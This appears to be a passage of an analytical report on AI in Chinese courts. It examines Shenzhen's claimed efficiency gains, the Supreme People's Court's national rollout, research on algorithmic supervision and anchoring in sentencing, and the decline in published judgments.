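The headline of *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) is based on a 50 per cent rise in cases per judge, from 495 to 744. Cases per judge measure output rather than speed. Judges can conclude more cases because they work longer hours, have more assistants or receive simpler cases, while each litigant waits as long as before.

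Zheng also reports that Shenzhen's judges handled 261 more cases than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province, which puts the provincial average at 483. Shenzhen's figure was already higher than that in 2024, when the system ran for only half the year, so part of the gap probably has causes other than AI.

The usage figures also cast doubt on how much of the increase was due to AI. Shenzhen's courts concluded 773,828 cases in 2025. The system had given deep assistance in fewer cases than that over its first 26 months, so a large share of cases must have been concluded without it. Some of these were probably routine claims, and judges who handle small-loan cases told Liu that the system was of little use to them. If such cases made up much of the increase, AI would explain less of it than the total suggests.

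The two articles also do not say whether Shenzhen adjusted its 2024 and 2025 totals for the change in when courts register disputes, as the SPC did for national totals. Court output can rise sharply without a system like Shenzhen's. Courts across China concluded 13.4 per cent more cases in 2023 than in 2022, according to the SPC's March 2024 work report, before that system was in use.

Fewer appeals and reversals are better evidence of quality, because simply rushing cases might increase both. But Southern Metropolis Daily gives no starting rates, and appeals also fall when a court settles more disputes or hears more cases that nobody seriously contests. The national appeal rate fell in 2025 too, by 2.4 percentage points.

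In the white paper, the Shenzhen courts credit their results to AI combined with better case management, more specialised panels and efforts to motivate staff. All of these changed at about the same time, so the published totals do not show how much each contributed. If the courts had introduced the AI system in stages, comparing similar judges with and without it could have shown its effect.

### The national rollout

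The SPC has set up a joint centre in Shenzhen and added the system's functions to its national "one network" platform. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a post by a Guizhou broadcaster, reports trials in 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces, to be followed by gradual expansion nationwide. The post calls the results "very good" but gives no figures from these courts. Such figures would be more informative than Shenzhen's, since a program that works in a rich city with digital files may do less for a court that still relies on paper. Liu told Yicai that some courts in central and western China have weaker equipment and lighter caseloads, and may not need the system.

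The SPC reports results for the platform in the annex to the March 2026 work report. It explains there that local courts had each built their own systems, which could not connect or share data. It had made a similar complaint in the Development Plan seven years earlier. In eight areas that had tested the platform for more than six months, including Zhejiang, Sichuan and Henan, rates of appeal and of requests for retrial were generally better than the national average. The SPC does not give these areas' earlier rates, so they may already have been better before the tests. In Hunan, the share of first-instance civil cases filed online rose by 15 percentage points. This figure is more useful because it compares the same courts before and after, but the gain is in convenience and is unrelated to AI.

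The SPC gave the legislature no figures on AI use in March 2026. It promised only to develop AI assistance "prudently" and in an auxiliary role. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described this as a firm stance against unchecked use of AI in the courtroom.

The SPC's more recent statistics still mostly cover digitisation. For the first half of 2026, the SPC reported that nearly 700,000 lawyers had registered on its online service platform. About 70 per cent of parties and lawyers who applied to file a case chose a structured form for their complaint, almost 19 percentage points more than a year earlier. These forms may help AI systems indirectly, because they present the facts under fixed headings rather than in free text.

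By November 2026 the SPC was describing its trials of AI assistance as a success at this stage, again without giving numbers. According to the SPC, participants in its meetings that month agreed on thorough testing and gradual expansion. They also agreed that courts must not push ahead blindly to attract publicity or to be first.

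## What independent researchers have found

Outside researchers cannot inspect the courts' private network. Most have questioned judges or read official documents closely, and a few have obtained data from a court or a prosecution office. They tend to agree with the SPC that courts have become more convenient to use, but they are much more critical about openness and judges' freedom to decide cases.

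### What judges thought of the Fifth Outline

*The Party's Court or the Court for the Parties* (Shen and Chan, 2025) assesses the reforms of 2019–2023 from the perspective of front-line judges, 38 per cent of whom considered the reforms very effective. Shen and Chan conclude that the reforms gave litigants more convenient services and tied judges' pay closely to their performance. However, they found that smart courts did not adequately keep technology up to date, secure data or protect privacy.

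The 38 per cent figure covers the whole reform, in which smart courts were only one of ten areas, so it does not measure approval of court software. Some of the other 62 per cent may have thought the reform fairly effective. Judges are well placed to know whether their software is out of date, but they know less about whether litigants find a service convenient or whether a database is secure. Because equipment varies so much between China's 3,500 courts, a percentage from one group of judges may not hold for the rest.

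Shen and Chan also report that the Party and the courts have grown closer, although the reform aimed to make judging more independent, and that local governments still interfere in cases. Judges gain little by telling a researcher this, so these criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise.

### Why results differ from court to court

The complaint about outdated technology fits the way smart courts developed. Papagianneas argues that local courts ended up with different technical and legal standards because they had worked out the details themselves. Once the SPC wanted a national system, it had to connect or replace the existing ones, which is slow and expensive. The SPC had seen this risk early. In its 2013 plan, it reserved the planning of new information systems for itself but let local courts develop their own applications if these met central standards.

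Papagianneas takes the clearest example from a 2017 study by Xu of two provincial high courts that the SPC had chosen to pilot "e-courts". Jilin's court moved as much existing work as possible online, for all types of case and every court in the province, and linked its system to the police and prosecutors. Zhejiang's court dealt only with disputes over purchases on Taobao and Tmall, two shopping sites owned by Alibaba. It redesigned the process so that everything could happen online, and relied on Alibaba for data and cloud computing.

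Pilots ought to differ, so this contrast is not a failure in itself, but it becomes a problem when nobody merges the results. Papagianneas found that the national process website and the "mobile micro courts" offered overlapping services, and that it was unclear which took precedence. The best evidence that data ended up in separate silos comes from the SPC, which was still complaining in March 2026 that locally built systems could not connect.

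A uniform reform designed in Beijing can also fail because of local conditions. One example Finder gave, in a talk in Shanghai on 30 November 2024 published in the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Some Observations on the Judicial Reform Process*, was a set of pilots for divorce and other family cases, which a team at Xiamen University had assessed. Urban courts could call on counsellors and trained mediators, while rural courts generally had none. Overworked judges went back to their usual practice and followed the new one only when the court needed material for a news release.

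Finder's second example was the SPC's indicators for measuring the quality of courts' work. The SPC piloted new indicators for half a year, introduced them everywhere, and nine months later cut them from 26 to 18 to lighten the load on lower courts. Finder infers that judges had reacted very badly, and wonders whether the pilot courts had told the SPC what it wanted to hear. Some judges called the indicators a case of "building a cart behind closed doors", a Chinese idiom for designing something without considering its users.

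Neither example involves AI, but both are reasons to be cautious about extending Shenzhen's system to other provinces. Courts that volunteer for a pilot, or that the SPC selects for one, have an interest in reporting success. Judges elsewhere may use the program only when someone is tracking whether they do.

### Helping judges and supervising them

Before the reforms that began in 2014, a junior judge with a difficult case reported it to a superior, who might take it to a division meeting or to the court's adjudication committee. The reforms made judges more responsible for their own decisions, but court leaders kept a power called "trial supervision and management", which lets them intervene in sensitive cases. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that software makes this power easier to use, because it can pick out the cases that leaders may want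 to look at and leave the rest to ordinary legal rules.

One of the two courts in that study, the intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan, had faced this conflict. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, many judges there resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently, while senior officials worried that others would mistake their supervision for improper interference. The court responded by building a new supervision procedure into a digital platform. Several provincial courts have developed similar platforms, including one designed by Jiangxi's high court, which is Papagianneas's other example.

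Officials argue that such systems make justice fairer. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) examines what "fair" means in the policy documents, plans, white papers and regulations behind smart courts. Above all, it means that courts apply the same rules in the same way in every case, whoever the parties are. Software can help with that, and it can also let superiors monitor judges' conduct and let the public see some of the proceedings. This is appealing in a country where corruption and local favouritism have damaged trust in the courts. A litigant without connections may well be better off if the judge has to explain an unusual result.

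Papagianneas and Junius find that, in these documents, fair procedure is a means to Party legitimacy, social stability and convenience for users. They conclude that automation counts as fair partly because it helps the Party-state intervene when it thinks it must. Other scholars have warned that smart courts may discourage judges from disagreeing with an algorithm, or make them feel constantly watched. Papagianneas and Junius reply that these scholars treat closer control as an unwanted side effect when it may be one of the aims.

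Both studies are better evidence of what the courts' leaders wanted than of what happened. Papagianneas took the Yibin and Jiangxi cases from the annual CASS reports, which present them as models for other courts, and did not examine how judges used the platforms.

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on both documents and fieldwork, and gives a closer view of daily practice. Luo describes judges who must justify to their court's leaders any departure from similar cases before they can proceed, although officials inside the court often define what counts as similar. One provincial high court called this a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in a Jiangsu court said that a program for drafting judgments offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views. Litigants also said that keyword-based filing systems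 might reject complex or unusual claims.

These accounts make the pressure on judges believable, but Luo does not report how often alerts appear or how often judges override them, so it is unclear how many judgments the alerts change.

### What AI does to decisions

The most detailed figures from outside the courts concern Shanghai's 206 System for criminal cases. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, used data from the city's prosecution service. Prosecution staff enter the details of a case, and the system suggests a sentence based on past verdicts and more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it.

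These are real gains if the two groups of cases were alike, but prosecutors could have used the system more in routine cases, which go faster and cause less disagreement anyway. Judges can use the 206 System too, so a judge may accept a recommendation because the same software has suggested a similar sentence. The higher acceptance rate would then show that sentences are becoming more uniform, which is what the SPC wants, but not that they are becoming more just.

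Wu and Lin's fieldwork points to an "anchoring" effect, in which the first number a person sees pulls the final decision towards it. Prosecutors who had seen the suggested sentence found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. The suggested sentence can also influence defendants. In 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant admits guilt in return for leniency, and a prosecutor may show the defendant the suggested sentence while they negotiate. Defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge it and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it.

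Wu and Lin suggest giving the defence access, and having judges form an opinion before they consult the software. Shenzhen's judges already decide before their courts' language model drafts the reasoning. Liu and Li studied this arrangement in *How do judges use large language models* (2024) and think it carries a risk. Judges can discover that a decision is wrong by writing out the reasons for it. A model that produces good reasons for whatever the judge has decided removes that check and may strengthen a mistaken first impression. Liu says in the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

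Liu and Li tested this risk in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence, so it remains plausible but unproven. Changing whether the judge or the AI answers first does not obviously solve the problem. A judge who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, and one who decides first may receive only arguments supporting that decision. Courts could test a judge's preliminary view by asking the model for the best case against it.

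Liu has also studied how people react to AI-written reasoning. The HKU Faculty of Law's page *Prof. John Zhuang Liu* lists his 2026 paper with Huijun Jia, "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". Its title indicates that people could not tell the reasoning from a human's but valued it less once they learned that AI had written it. If litigants react the same way, courts have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and the SPC's 2022 Opinion does not require them to tell the parties.

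It is hard to establish how many judges use generative AI. According to an official 2023 report quoted in *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick 2026), 98 per cent of courts used generative AI, over 97 per cent had software that suggests similar cases, and 91 per cent had sentencing tools. The first figure almost certainly includes older programs that fill in templates, because Shenzhen introduced its system only in June 2024, and Liu and Li consider that system arguably the first systematic use of a large language model by any court in the world to write judicial opinions. All three figures also count courts, so they do not show how much judges use the tools.

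Sprick also tried to find out how the SPC had tested its own language model, launched under the Faxin name in November 2024, but could not. LawBench, a public benchmark for Chinese legal AI, has no published result for the Faxin model. Other models did very well on LawBench at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right article of a law and applying it. Language models have improved so quickly that these scores may not reflect the models courts use today.

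Sprick worries more about politically sensitive cases. Developers of Chinese AI systems must align them with the "socialist core values", and a judge who faces a risky decision may find it comforting to share responsibility with an officially approved program. Sprick argues from incentives and does not offer cases in which this has happened.

### The dispute over published judgments

Researchers could check some of these claims if they had enough judgments to compare. For example, they could test whether sentences for similar thefts have become more alike since courts introduced similar-case software. But from 2021 the SPC reduced what it made available on China Judgments Online, and local courts followed. Papagianneas cites a 2022 study by Luo and Kellogg, who found that courts had removed criminal and administrative cases on a large scale, often ones that officials might consider sensitive.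 Users now must register with a phone number, and a search displays only the first 600 results.

Shen and Chan also found that openness had declined. Some of the criticism comes from leading Chinese academics. In Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*, the law professor He Haibo argues that publishing judgments will increase trust in the courts by letting people see that most decisions stand up to scrutiny.

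The SPC replies that publication is growing again. It reported that courts put more than 8.1 million new judgments online between January and November 2024, 67.3 per cent more than in the same months of 2023. According to Global Times, the SPC and the provincial high courts published five times as many judgments as a year before. These figures are good evidence of a recovery from 2023, when the total for those months must have been about 4.8 million.

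The SPC's figures do not show a return to the earlier level of publication. The website gathered 137 million decisions between 2013 and November 2022, an average of about 15 million a year, and the 2024 figure implies fewer than 9 million for a full year. Sprick puts the 2026 total at almost 160 million, so the collection has grown by less than 7 million a year since late 2022. The SPC's figures also cover only new publications, so they do not show whether courts have restored the decisions they removed or now publish the criminal and administrative cases that Luo and Kellogg found missing.

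The SPC has reasons for some restrictions, since judgments contain personal details and business information. It plans better rules for anonymizing them and new rules on how outsiders may obtain and use court data. The effect on research will depend on those rules. If courts withhold judgments selectively, the remaining ones give a distorted picture, however many there are.

Even a complete database would not answer every question. Benjamin Chen (2025), in *Big Data Cannot Answer All Questions About Chinese Courts*, uses the example of whether rich parties win because they are rich. Comparing only parties who have lawyers might not settle this, because poorer parties may hire a lawyer mainly when their case is doubtful, and would then lose more often for that reason alone. Comparing judgments written with and without AI could mislead in a similar way if judges choose which cases to use it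 in.

Random assignment avoids this problem, and Chinese courts have allowed it at least once. Liu and Yingmao Tang had 85 real trials randomly assigned to be broadcast live or not, and analysed how everyone spoke and behaved. Judges and lawyers did not change their behaviour when trials were broadcast, but litigants seemed nervous, spoke more slowly and conveyed less information. Courts could test AI tools in the same way.

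In a talk published by the Supreme People's Court Monitor, Finder declines for now to call the past decade of judicial reform a success or a failure. Finder says significant gaps in the available information prevent a comprehensive and objective assessment, even by someone who has had a minor part in drafting and evaluating the reforms. The official view is that the reforms have succeeded. Front-line judges often say the reforms have failed, which Finder takes as frustration with parts of their design rather than a literal verdict.
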